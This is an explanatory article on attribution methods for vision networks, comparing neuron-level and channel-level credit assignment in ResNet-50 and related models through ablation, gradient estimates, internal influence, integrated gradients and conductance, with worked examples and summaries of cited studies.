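# Neuron attribution in vision networks and how it compares with channel attribution

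## Neurons, channels and attributions in a vision network

Neuron attribution is a family of methods for dividing the credit for one output of a neural network among the units inside it. An image classifier passes a photograph through a sequence of layers to produce a score for each possible label. The intermediate layers produce thousands of numbers called activations. When a classifier labels a photograph "labrador", an attribution method gives each activation a signed share of the labrador score, positive if the activation raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Channel attribution does the same for larger groups of activations, where each group is the output of one learned detector over the whole image. Researchers use both to find out which detectors a decision depended on. The two levels are easy to confuse, partly because authors use the word "neuron" for either.

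### The activation block

Most of these methods were developed on convolutional networks, which are built mainly from filters, small grids of learned weights. A convolutional layer slides each filter across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the total through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a filter with weights 1, 0, −1 and a bias of zero fits in three places on a row of pixels with brightness 5, 5, 0, 0, 0. The same weights therefore produce three activations, 5, 5 and 0, and the filter responds where the row goes from bright to dark.

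For images the general rule, with the filter moving one step at a time, is

$$A[x,y,k] = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k + \sum_{u,v,c} F_k[u,v,c]\; X[x+u,\,y+v,\,c]\Big)$$

where X is the input, c runs over the input's channels (red, green and blue in the first layer) and F_k is filter number k. The location (x, y) appears in the input and in the output, but the weights do not depend on it. One filter therefore makes one flat map of activations, a channel, and the maps of all the filters stack up into a block with a height, a width and as many channels as there are filters.

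Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of course notes, calculates how many parameters this sharing saves. The network that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 55 × 55 positions and 96 filters in its first layer, which makes 290,400 neurons. Each neuron uses 363 weights and a bias to process an 11 × 11 patch in three colours. The layer would need about 106 million parameters if every neuron had its own set, but it needs only 34,944 with one set per channel.

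The running example is the last block of ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, this block outputs a 7 × 7 grid of positions with 2,048 channels, which gives 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 neurons. The network then averages each channel over the 49 positions, and a fully connected layer computes each of the 1,000 class scores as a weighted sum of all 2,048 averages.

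Shortcuts in ResNet-50's blocks complicate the rule that each channel comes from one filter. The network, designed by He and colleagues, adds a block's input to the output of its last filters, channel by channel, and applies the ReLU after the addition. An activation of 3.0 in the final grid may consist of 1.2 from the filter and 1.8 carried over from the previous block. Setting the filter's output to zero would leave the 1.8, whereas setting the channel to zero would remove the full 3.0. For ResNet-50, "channel" will mean the sum after the ReLU, since the class scores depend on it.

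### Three ways to slice the block

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, shows such a block as a cube and divides it into single cells, channels or positions. The table shows these divisions for ResNet-50, using a hypothetical example in which one of the 2,048 channels responds to floppy ears. A colon in the index means "all values along this axis".

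| Slice | Index | Activations in one slice | Slices in the block | Question about a labrador photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | [x, y, k] | 1 | 100,352 | Did the floppy-ear detector, at this spot, raise the labrador score? |
| Channel | [:, :, k] | 49 | 2,048 | How much did the floppy-ear detector contribute over the whole image? |
| Position | [x, y, :] | 2,048 | 49 | How much did all the detectors together contribute at this spot? |

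Each position in the 7 × 7 grid corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, but its neurons depend on a much larger area of the image because of the stacked filters in the layers below. Attribution to single neurons keeps both the location and the detector, whereas channel attribution loses the location and position attribution loses the detector. However, there are too many neurons for anyone to read through.

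The article found several floppy-ear detectors in GoogLeNet, which differ slightly in the droopiness and length of the ears and in the surroundings they respond to. A question about "the" floppy-ear detector can therefore involve several channels.

### What "neuron" refers to

The course notes from Stanford treat every entry of the block as the output of a neuron, which is the older, more literal usage. Much of the attribution literature works with whole channels, and some of it calls them neurons. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, write "neurons (filters)" and count 17,216 of them in Inception-v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet. *NeurFlow* (2025), a method for tracing how groups of units work together, uses the word for both a unit of a linear layer and a whole feature map (a channel). Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define their measure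 for a single hidden unit, but for images they score each filter by adding up the scores of its neurons.

"Neuron" has another meaning in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process one list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for an activation that comes out of the first linear layer of a transformer block's feed-forward module. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) instead uses "unit" for any single number that the network computes from its input. Units include neurons, channels, directions (weighted combinations of neurons) and the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activations into more interpretable parts.

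"Neuron" can mean a single activation or a whole channel, so it can be unclear what an experiment did. Removing "the 20 most important neurons" from the last block of ResNet-50 could mean removing 20 of its 100,352 activations, or 20 channels, which contain 980 activations. Calling a channel a neuron also creates a second problem, because a neuron is supposed to have one value and a channel has 49. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that existing work often pools the map into a single number by taking its average or its maximum. These two methods can rank channels very differently. For example, a channel with one activation of 9.8 and 48 zeros has the same average as a channel with 0.2 everywhere, but its maximum is 9.8 instead of 0.2.

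Below, "neuron" means one activation value, at one position in one channel, and "channel" means the whole map of these values, whatever terms a cited paper uses. A fully connected layer has no positions, so a neuron is a unit of the layer. After the averaging step in ResNet-50, each channel is a single number, so a neuron and a channel are the same thing.

### One score worked through by hand

The end of ResNet-50 is simple enough to show the basic terms with actual arithmetic. The score for a class is

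$$S = b + \sum_{k} w_k \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} A[x,y,k]$$

with one weight w_k per channel and a bias b. The values that follow are invented.

The target score is the number being explained, here S for "labrador". Suppose S is 12.0, the score for "poodle" is 10.0, and these are the only two classes. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives labrador 0.88. If switching off part of the network lowers only the poodle score, to 8.0, labrador's probability rises to 0.98, although the evidence for a labrador has not changed. This is a good reason to explain the score before the softmax, as Dhamdhere and colleagues do. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that excite a chosen part of a network, describes the same problem, that the easiest way to raise a class probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely.

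The gradient of a neuron is the rate at which the target score changes with that neuron's activation. If the floppy-ear channel has weight 0.98, each of its 49 neurons has a gradient of 0.98 / 49 = 0.02, so raising one neuron's activation by 1 takes the score from 12.00 to 12.02. The simplest attribution in use is activation times gradient, which gives a neuron in this channel with activation 3.0 an attribution of 3.0 × 0.02 = 0.06.

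That figure is implicitly relative to an activation of zero. The reference point is called the baseline, and it can be an activation or an input, commonly a black image. If the same neuron has an activation of 1.0 on a black image, its contribution relative to that baseline is (3.0 − 1.0) × 0.02 = 0.04, a third less, even though the network and the photograph haven't changed.

An attribution method has completeness if its scores for a layer add up to the target score minus the target score at the baseline. If the baseline sets all activations to zero, S there equals the bias, say 0.5, so the 100,352 attributions must sum to 11.5. Completeness is useful for checking that the total is right, but it tests little else, because a method that gave every neuron the same share, 11.5 / 100,352 or about 0.0001, would pass without explaining anything about the score.

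Ablation means replacing a unit's activation with a fixed value and recording how the target score changes. Setting the neuron above to zero lowers the score from 12.00 to 11.94. If the channel's activations average 1.0, setting the whole channel to zero lowers the score by 0.98 × 1.0, to 11.02.

Faithfulness is the degree to which attributions predict these changes. If one method gives the neuron 0.06 and another gives it 0.30, and removing the neuron lowers the output by 0.06, the first method is right about this neuron and the second is five times too high. Researchers usually summarise many such comparisons in a correlation or an average error. They can't rely on inspection alone because, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out, it is notoriously hard to tell whether an odd-looking attribution comes from a bad method or from strange behaviour in the network itself.

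In this example, activation times gradient matches ablation exactly because only an average and a weighted sum lie between the last block and the scores. This is specific to the end of the network, since earlier neurons have more layers and ReLUs between them and the scores. A gradient describes only the effect of a small change in a neuron's activation, which can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing the neuron.

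### Activation strength, pictures and heatmaps

Activation strength is the measure people most commonly confuse with attribution, because they assume a strongly active neuron must matter. It doesn't show whether a neuron raises or lowers a class score, since an activation after a ReLU is never negative even when its influence is. If another channel has weight −0.98 for labrador, a neuron in it with activation 3.0 contributes −0.06, even though it has the same activation as the neuron that raised the score. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested activation strength and other measures on 100 ImageNet validation images with the GoogLeNet architecture. They removed highly ranked filters one at a time and compared each measure's scores with the drop in the target score. For activation strength the correlation was 0.07, close to zero. They looked only at the ten top-ranked filters per image, so the correlation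 covers only the order among strong candidates, which is the order people usually want.

*Feature Visualization* starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until it excites a chosen neuron or channel. The resulting picture shows what kind of input drives the unit in general. Unlike an attribution, it does not show whether the unit contributed to the labrador score of one photograph. The picture can also be hard to interpret, as with one unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Pictures and attributions work well together. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* labels channels with the pictures and uses the attributions to choose which channels to show.

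A pixel heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of the photograph that most affected the output. It may show that the region around the ears mattered without showing whether it mattered through a floppy-ear detector or a fur detector. According to the same article, pixels may not be the right unit, because the meaning of one pixel depends heavily on the others and changes with brightness or contrast. Some heatmaps don't score pixels at all. Software often takes 49 scores for positions in a hidden layer, arranged in a 7 × 7 grid, and stretches them over the photograph, which makes them look like pixel scores.

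### Two dependences, and Captum's names for them

Explaining a hidden neuron means explaining both how it depends on the pixels and how the output depends on it. Oikarinen and colleagues separate the two by cutting the network at the neuron's layer. The lower part maps an image to the neuron's activation, and the upper part maps the activations of all the neurons in that layer to the output. They call an explanation of the lower part input-based and an explanation of the upper part output-based, and regard the two as different problems that may need different methods. Neuron attribution, as the term is used here, concerns the upper part.

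Captum, an open-source library for the deep-learning framework PyTorch, implements most of the standard methods, but its terms differ from those in most papers. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues presented the library in *Captum* (2021). Its *Algorithm Descriptions* define "layer attribution" as the contribution of each neuron in a given layer to the model's output, which most papers would call neuron attribution. Captum uses "neuron attribution" for the contribution of each input feature, such as a pixel, to the activation of one hidden neuron.

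Captum's layer and neuron attribution methods differ in what they score, as the shapes of their results show. The library's documentation uses a small classifier for images of 3 × 32 × 32 values, whose first convolutional layer has 12 channels of 32 × 32 neurons. In the *Layer Attribution* examples, the user picks a class and gets back 12 × 32 × 32 = 12,288 scores, one for each neuron in the layer. In the *Neuron Attribution* examples, the user picks the neuron at index (4, 1, 2), meaning channel 4, row 1, column 2, and gets back 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 scores, one for each input value. Most of the neuron methods also accept a range of indices, such as all of channel 4. Captum then returns a single explanation for the sum of those neurons, not one for each neuron.

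The labels have exceptions even within the library. "Layer Activation" is classed as a layer attribution, although it only returns the activations, without reference to any output. "Neuron Conductance" is classed as a neuron attribution but requires a target class, because it measures how much of each pixel's effect on the output passes through the chosen neuron. PyTorch's own tutorial is even less precise, describing layer attribution as examining a hidden layer's activity after a particular input, which could also describe activation strength. For the labrador question in ResNet-50, the right choice is a layer method with "labrador" as the target, which returns a block of 2,048 × 7 × 7 signed numbers.

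## Removing a unit, and estimating the effect from a gradient

The most direct way to check an attribution is to change the unit and run the network again. The ablation effect of a unit is the target score before its removal minus the target score after it:

$$E(r) = S(a) - S(r)$$

Here a is the unit's activation on the image, r is the value that replaces it, and S is the target score as a function of this activation, with the rest of the layer held fixed. A positive effect means that the unit raised the score. For a channel in the last block of ResNet-50, a and r are lists of 49 values, and the experimenter replaces all 49 activations at once. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, subtract in the opposite order, so a unit that raises the score gets a negative effect.

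To ablate a filter, some researchers overwrite its activations and others set its weights to zero. The two methods are equivalent in a plain convolutional layer if the bias is also set to zero. They differ in ResNet-50 because of its shortcuts and because batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each filter's output, still adds its shift when the weights are zero. Shah and colleagues, who work with the weights of 22,720 filters in ResNet-50, remark that neither method really removes a component. Both shift the activations away from their usual distribution, and the ablation effect measures the network's response to that shift.

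### What to put in the unit's place

The floppy-ear neuron from the worked example has activation 3.0 and gradient 0.02, so the estimated effect of ablating it is (3.0 − r) × 0.02, where r is the replacement value. The table uses invented values of r.

| Replacement | r | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.060 |
| Mean over a dataset | 0.8 | 0.044 |
| Value at a baseline input (a black image) | 1.0 | 0.040 |
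| Value from another image (a beagle) | 3.5 | −0.010 |

The beagle excited the neuron more than the labrador did, so the effect changes sign. All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and an ablation result is hard to interpret without its replacement value.

Zero is the most common replacement value and the easiest to implement. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, explains that setting a component's output to zero removes both its average and its variation around that average, whereas setting it to the mean removes only the variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no general reason why a network should treat zero as neutral. After a ReLU, zero at least means that the detector didn't fire, but that can be informative too. *What is Missing?* (2026) reports that 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 encode the absence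 of some concept, meaning that the concept pushes the channel's activation down. If pointed ears suppress the floppy-ear channel, setting that channel to zero could add evidence for a German shepherd as well as remove evidence for a labrador.

Replacing a channel's activations with their mean has the opposite weakness. A channel that stays silent on most images and fires strongly on a few almost never takes its mean value. Writing 0.8 into all 49 positions gives the next layer the signal for faint floppy ears everywhere in the picture, including the sky.

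A black image supplies values that the network actually computes, and it matches the baseline of many gradient methods. But a black image is unlike any photograph, and the experimenter mixes its values with activations from a photograph of a labrador. Values from another photograph are more ordinary, but the mixture is still artificial. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. One image gives the pair (1, 0), measured from the centre, and another gives (0, 1). Taking one value from each image can give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, although each value is normal on its own. Their proof covers nearly every shape; the exception is a box whose sides line up with the neurons'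 axes.

Grant and colleagues call a shift outside the natural range harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't, because the output then reflects a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that swapping activations introduces interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and the replacement.

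Two pieces of work try to measure how much of the damage is an artefact. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of what the unit knew about this image, from spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. They search for the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss}(x, r)\big]$$

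where the loss compares the ablated network's output with the original output. No replacement chosen independently of the image can do better on average, so any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the minimum was 11% of the damage from zero for the median component, 33% of the damage from the mean and 18% of the damage from another input's value. Those components were attention heads (units that move information between words) and whole layers, so the percentages may not carry over to a single channel in a vision network. Even the ranking doesn't seem to carry over. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of channels from convolutional networks and found zero significantly less damaging than the mean. One plausible reason is that a channel after a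 ReLU often is zero.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replace a whole block's output with its mean, then repeat the test with the channels of that change shuffled, which keeps its size exactly the same. If removing the block hurts accuracy because information is lost, it should hurt more than the shuffled change. In the smallest MambaVision model, it didn't. Removing one block lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the two effects differed in seven of twelve layers, and in the first layer the shuffled change was more harmful by 8.7 points. Kousar and Zia also replaced block outputs with those from other images, which hurt accuracy significantly more than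 using the mean in seven of MambaVision's twelve blocks. Size alone would roughly predict this, since the difference between the outputs for two random images is about √2 times as large as one output's distance from the mean. Blocks are far bigger than channels, but the effect of ablating a channel may also partly reflect how sensitive the network is to any change at that point, regardless of what the channel was doing.

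### Activation times gradient, derived

Finding the ablation effect of every neuron in the last block of ResNet-50 takes 100,352 extra runs per image. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all of these neurons, so people want to use the gradients to estimate the effects.

The estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion. If S is smooth, then its value at zero is

$$S(0) = S(a) - a\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} + \frac{a^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial a^2}\Big|_{\xi}$$

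where the gradient is the one at the actual activation a, and ξ is some point between 0 and a. Dropping the last term and rearranging gives

$$E(0) = S(a) - S(0) \approx a\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

which is activation times gradient. For a replacement value other than zero, the same steps give (a − r) times the gradient. So activation times gradient is an estimate of zero ablation in particular, and it would be unfair to judge it against mean ablation.

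Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived the formula to find channels they could delete from a network. They called the result of removing each channel in turn the "oracle", and replaced it with the estimate because VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, has 4,224 channels to test. Their version uses the training loss instead of a class score. It averages the products over a channel's positions, then takes the absolute value, so the result doesn't distinguish helpful channels from harmful ones. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the full derivation for a single neuron.

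Molchanov and colleagues dropped the last term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because ReLUs tend to keep it small. In a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums, the class score is made of straight pieces joined at corners. The second derivative is zero on each straight piece, so the estimate is exact if there is no corner between a and zero. If there is a corner, the gradient at a gives no information about the slope on the other side of it.

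A single ReLU illustrates both cases. Suppose a neuron with activation 3 feeds into a ReLU whose output is the target score, and let c be the rest of the ReLU's input.

| Score | S before | S after setting a to 0 | Ablation effect | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + c), c = 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| ReLU(a + c), c = −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| ReLU(a + c), c = −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
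| ReLU(c − a), c = 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 3 × 0 = 0 |

With c = 1, the ReLU stays on as the activation falls from 3 to 0, and the estimate is exact. With c = −2, the ReLU switches off when the activation reaches 2. The rest of the fall doesn't change the score, but the estimate includes it and is three times too high. In the bottom row, the neuron holds the score down, and removing it would raise the score by 2. But the ReLU is off, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is also zero. Conductance and related methods reduce such errors by taking gradients at many points along a path from a baseline, instead of only at the end.

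### Three early studies of removal

Between 2018 and 2020, three groups tested how much single detectors matter in image classifiers by removing units and replacing them with zero. None used gradient estimates, so the numbers below are direct measurements.

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the important ones. They had a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. In the fully connected network they removed single neurons. In the convolutional networks they removed whole channels, though the paper calls both "units". Their measure of selectivity compares the class that excites a unit most with all the others:

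$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its mean for the other classes. A value of 1 means that the unit fires for one class only. Selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to the damage from removal. The rank correlation with the rise in loss was 0.095 for the neurons and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 channels, where early layers produced most of the negative relationship and later layers showed none. They concluded that methods which study highly selective units may be misleading.

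Networks trained on partly random labels, which a network can only learn by memorising, lost accuracy faster as more units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also kept more of their accuracy as units were removed than the five that did worst. A network that generalises well seems to depend less on any single channel.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, answered that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed one channel at a time, by setting a filter's weights and bias to zero, in AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs in 365 scene classes. Removing an AlexNet channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth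 hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing another channel lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class.

This is compatible with the earlier result, because a loss of 50 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. Removing selective channels did tend to cause the largest drops in single classes. The size of those drops may be overestimated, however, because Zhou and colleagues used the same 200 images per class to pick the worst-hit of the 365 classes and to measure its drop, and the largest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. This bias is less likely to explain their results for groups of channels. Removing the five channels that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points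 on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels made a negligible difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided the selection problem by ranking channels on training images and measuring the effect of removing them on other images. They set channel outputs to zero, without retraining, in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places, which has 512 channels. The four channels most important for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (chance is 50%). Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead removed the other 492 channels, accuracy on ski resorts was still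 77.7%, but overall accuracy fell to 2.1%. Averaged over all the scene classes, removing a class's top 20 channels reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points.

So a class can depend on a small set of channels, about 4% of the layer here. But in all three studies, the evidence from convolutional classifiers is about channels. Nobody removed a single activation at one position, and the only neurons removed one at a time were in the fully connected digit network.

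### Redundancy

GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors. Suppose two of them, with activations a₁ and a₂, feed a later unit that needs only one of them:

$$S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$$

If both activations are 1, the score is 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the score at 1, so both ablation effects are zero, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The detectors are redundant because either one is enough to keep the score at 1. The gradients are also zero, because the ReLU is off, so activation times gradient agrees with single ablation. Both methods assign each detector zero, even though the score depends entirely on the two detectors.

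The choice of measure can also make channels look redundant. In the last block of ResNet-50, the effects of channels on the labrador score add up, but accuracy changes only when another class overtakes labrador. With labrador at 12.0 and poodle at 10.0, removing one or two channels worth 0.98 each doesn't change the predicted label. Removing a third lowers labrador to 9.06 and changes the label to poodle, though that channel contributed no more than the others.

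Recent experiments have found considerable redundancy in trained vision networks. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) removed channels from a convolutional classifier given images of Birman cats. After 70% of the channels were removed at random, the average probability for "Birman" was still 0.83. The choice of channels also mattered, since the probability fell to 0.61 when the channels most associated with the cat's tail in one reference image were removed first.

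Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, tested whether other channels carry the missing information. They removed 2,720 channels, one at a time, from three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, then replaced each with a reconstruction from the eight best-matching channels in the same layer. Among removals that did noticeable damage, the reconstruction helped in 84% of cases and recovered a median of 69% of the loss. Recovery correlated more strongly with how well the other channels could reconstruct the missing one (rank correlation 0.42) than with how closely the missing channel was related to the correct class (0.23). The removals did damage even though most of the information was still in the layer, because the later layers had learned to read it from the removed channel and did not get it from the others without the reconstruction.

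Larger components compensate for each other too. Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision at once and lost 20.6 points of accuracy, seven times the sum of the six separate losses. Changes of the same size with shuffled channels compounded much less, to at most 2.5 times the sum, so the size of the disturbance can't explain most of this. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a more extreme case in small transformers, where removing a group of components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% each, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8%.

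Language models also contain backup components that have little effect until other components fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied eight known backup attention heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, with a score of 0.60 where 0.50 is chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. For information spread over many units, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. In its language model, removing a single unit had almost no effect, but removing a shared direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

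This may involve less active repair than it seems. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually varied the signal of a central neuron in language models instead of deleting it. Of 81 later units, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it, as they already did in the intact model. If a neuron adds 5 to a score and later units respond by subtracting 2, removing the neuron removes both effects and lowers the score by 3. The ablation effect is correctly measured as 3, but the neuron's own contribution is 5.

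This limits how far ablation can serve as the ground truth for attributions. Suppose one method gives each of the two floppy-ear detectors a score of 0 and another gives each 0.5. The zeros better predict the effect of removing one detector, but the halves exactly predict the loss of 1 from removing both, and they also satisfy completeness relative to zero. A test that removes one unit at a time would therefore mark the second method as unfaithful, while a test that removes units in groups, such as all the neurons of a channel, could reverse that verdict for the same network and scores.

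## Internal influence and conductance

Activation times gradient uses the gradient at a single point, so it can fail badly when the score has a corner between zero and the neuron's activation. In 2018 two research groups proposed measures that combine gradients from many points. Internal influence is a neuron's average gradient over a chosen set of images. Conductance adds up a neuron's effect on the score as a baseline image gradually turns into the photograph.

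### Averaging gradients over images

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define internal influence by three choices. The slice is the place where one cuts the network into a lower part h, which turns the image into activations, and an upper part g, which turns the activations into an output. The quantity of interest is the number to explain, such as the labrador score, or the labrador score minus the poodle score. The distribution of interest, P, is a collection of images with a weight for each. The influence of neuron j, whose activation is a_j, is its average gradient:

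$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{h(x)}\, P(x)\, dx$$

If P contains a single photograph, internal influence is the ordinary gradient. If P contains all labrador photographs, it shows which neurons usually raise the labrador score. P can also be the series of images between a black image and one photograph, which is the version Captum implements.

In the last block of ResNet-50, every neuron of the floppy-ear channel has an influence of 0.02 on the labrador score, whatever P is, because the gradient is the same for all images. This includes the neurons over the sky that don't fire. Internal influence measures how much the score would change per unit of activation, not how active the neuron is.

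Leino and colleagues prove that the average gradient is the only measure of an input's influence that satisfies three axioms. The first is that in a linear model, an input's influence must equal its coefficient. The second is that influence may depend only on how the network behaves on images in P, since its behaviour on other images is unpredictable. The third is that mixing two sets of images must mix their influences in the same proportions. Two further axioms extend the result to hidden neurons. A neuron's influence must not depend on where the network is sliced if the neuron and its effect on the output stay the same, and a neuron that exactly reproduces an input must have that input's influence.

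Changing the quantity of interest can change the explanation a lot. For a photograph that VGG16 labels "sports car", the two most influential units in one convolutional layer responded to a wheel and the side of the car, features most cars have. When Leino and colleagues instead explained the difference between the "sports car" and "convertible" outputs, the most influential unit responded to the hard top.

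### Detecting a class with 1% of a layer

Leino and colleagues ran their main experiments on the first fully connected layer of VGG16, which has 4,096 neurons and no spatial positions. They set neurons to zero in order of influence and recorded how fast the output for the class fell. A ranking averaged over the whole class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each image. For pixels, the class-wide ranking did much worse than the rankings for each image. This is expected, because the same pixel can show an ear in one photograph and grass in another.

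They then turned the network into a yes-or-no detector, or "expert", for each class. They kept the neurons with the largest positive influence and some of those with the largest negative influence, and set the rest of the layer to zero. The table gives recall, the share of the class's images that the detector found. Precision was 1.0 throughout, so there were no false alarms.

| Class | Full network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
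|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best experts used less than a quarter of the layer's neurons, and experts with as little as 1% of them, about 41 neurons, could match the full network. Experts chosen by activation needed at least half the layer to match it, and with about 1% they found no images of the class.

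Leino and colleagues picked the number of neurons that gave the highest recall, which may overstate how well both kinds of expert perform but doesn't explain the gap between them. A network can improve when most of a layer is missing, probably because the missing neurons also carried evidence for rival classes. So the experiment shows that a few influential neurons are enough to detect a class, but not that the full network doesn't use the others.

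### Integrated gradients

Conductance builds on a method for pixels, integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and moves in a straight line to the photograph x:

$$x(t) = x' + t\,(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

For a black baseline, x(0.3) is simply the photograph at 30% brightness. The attribution of input value i, such as the red value of one pixel, is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

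$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x(t)\big)\,dt$$

The method satisfies completeness because the small changes in the score along the line add up to the whole change, S(x) − S(x′). In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of S(x) − S(x′), and they recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off.

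The method gives credit to both of the redundant floppy-ear detectors, whereas single ablation and activation times gradient gave each detector zero. Their score was 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂). Suppose that a₁ and a₂ are the inputs, and both rise steadily from 0 to 1. The score rises during the first half of the path, where both gradients are 1, and is flat in the second half, where both are 0. Each detector therefore has an average gradient of 0.5 and an attribution of 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the full score of 1.

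Completeness holds on any smooth path, not just the straight line, because the small changes add up to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

Attributions also depend on the baseline. The recommended baseline has a score near zero and no visible content. A score near zero isn't enough on its own, because tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring its "elephant" score to zero. An attribution for "elephant" relative to that image would partly reflect those changes.

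### Conductance and the proof of completeness

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons with the chain rule. A pixel affects a hidden neuron, and the neuron affects the score, so the product of the two gradients is the part of the pixel's effect that passes through this neuron. The conductance of neuron j for input i is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

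with both gradients taken at x(t). Adding this up over all inputs i gives the neuron's total conductance, Cond_j, which is its attribution.

The values Cond_ij form a table with a row for each input value and a column for each neuron in the layer. Each row sums to the integrated gradient of that input, and each column sums to the conductance of that neuron. For example, a pixel's red value with an integrated gradient of 0.03 might have a conductance of 0.05 through a floppy-ear neuron and −0.02 through the other neurons combined.

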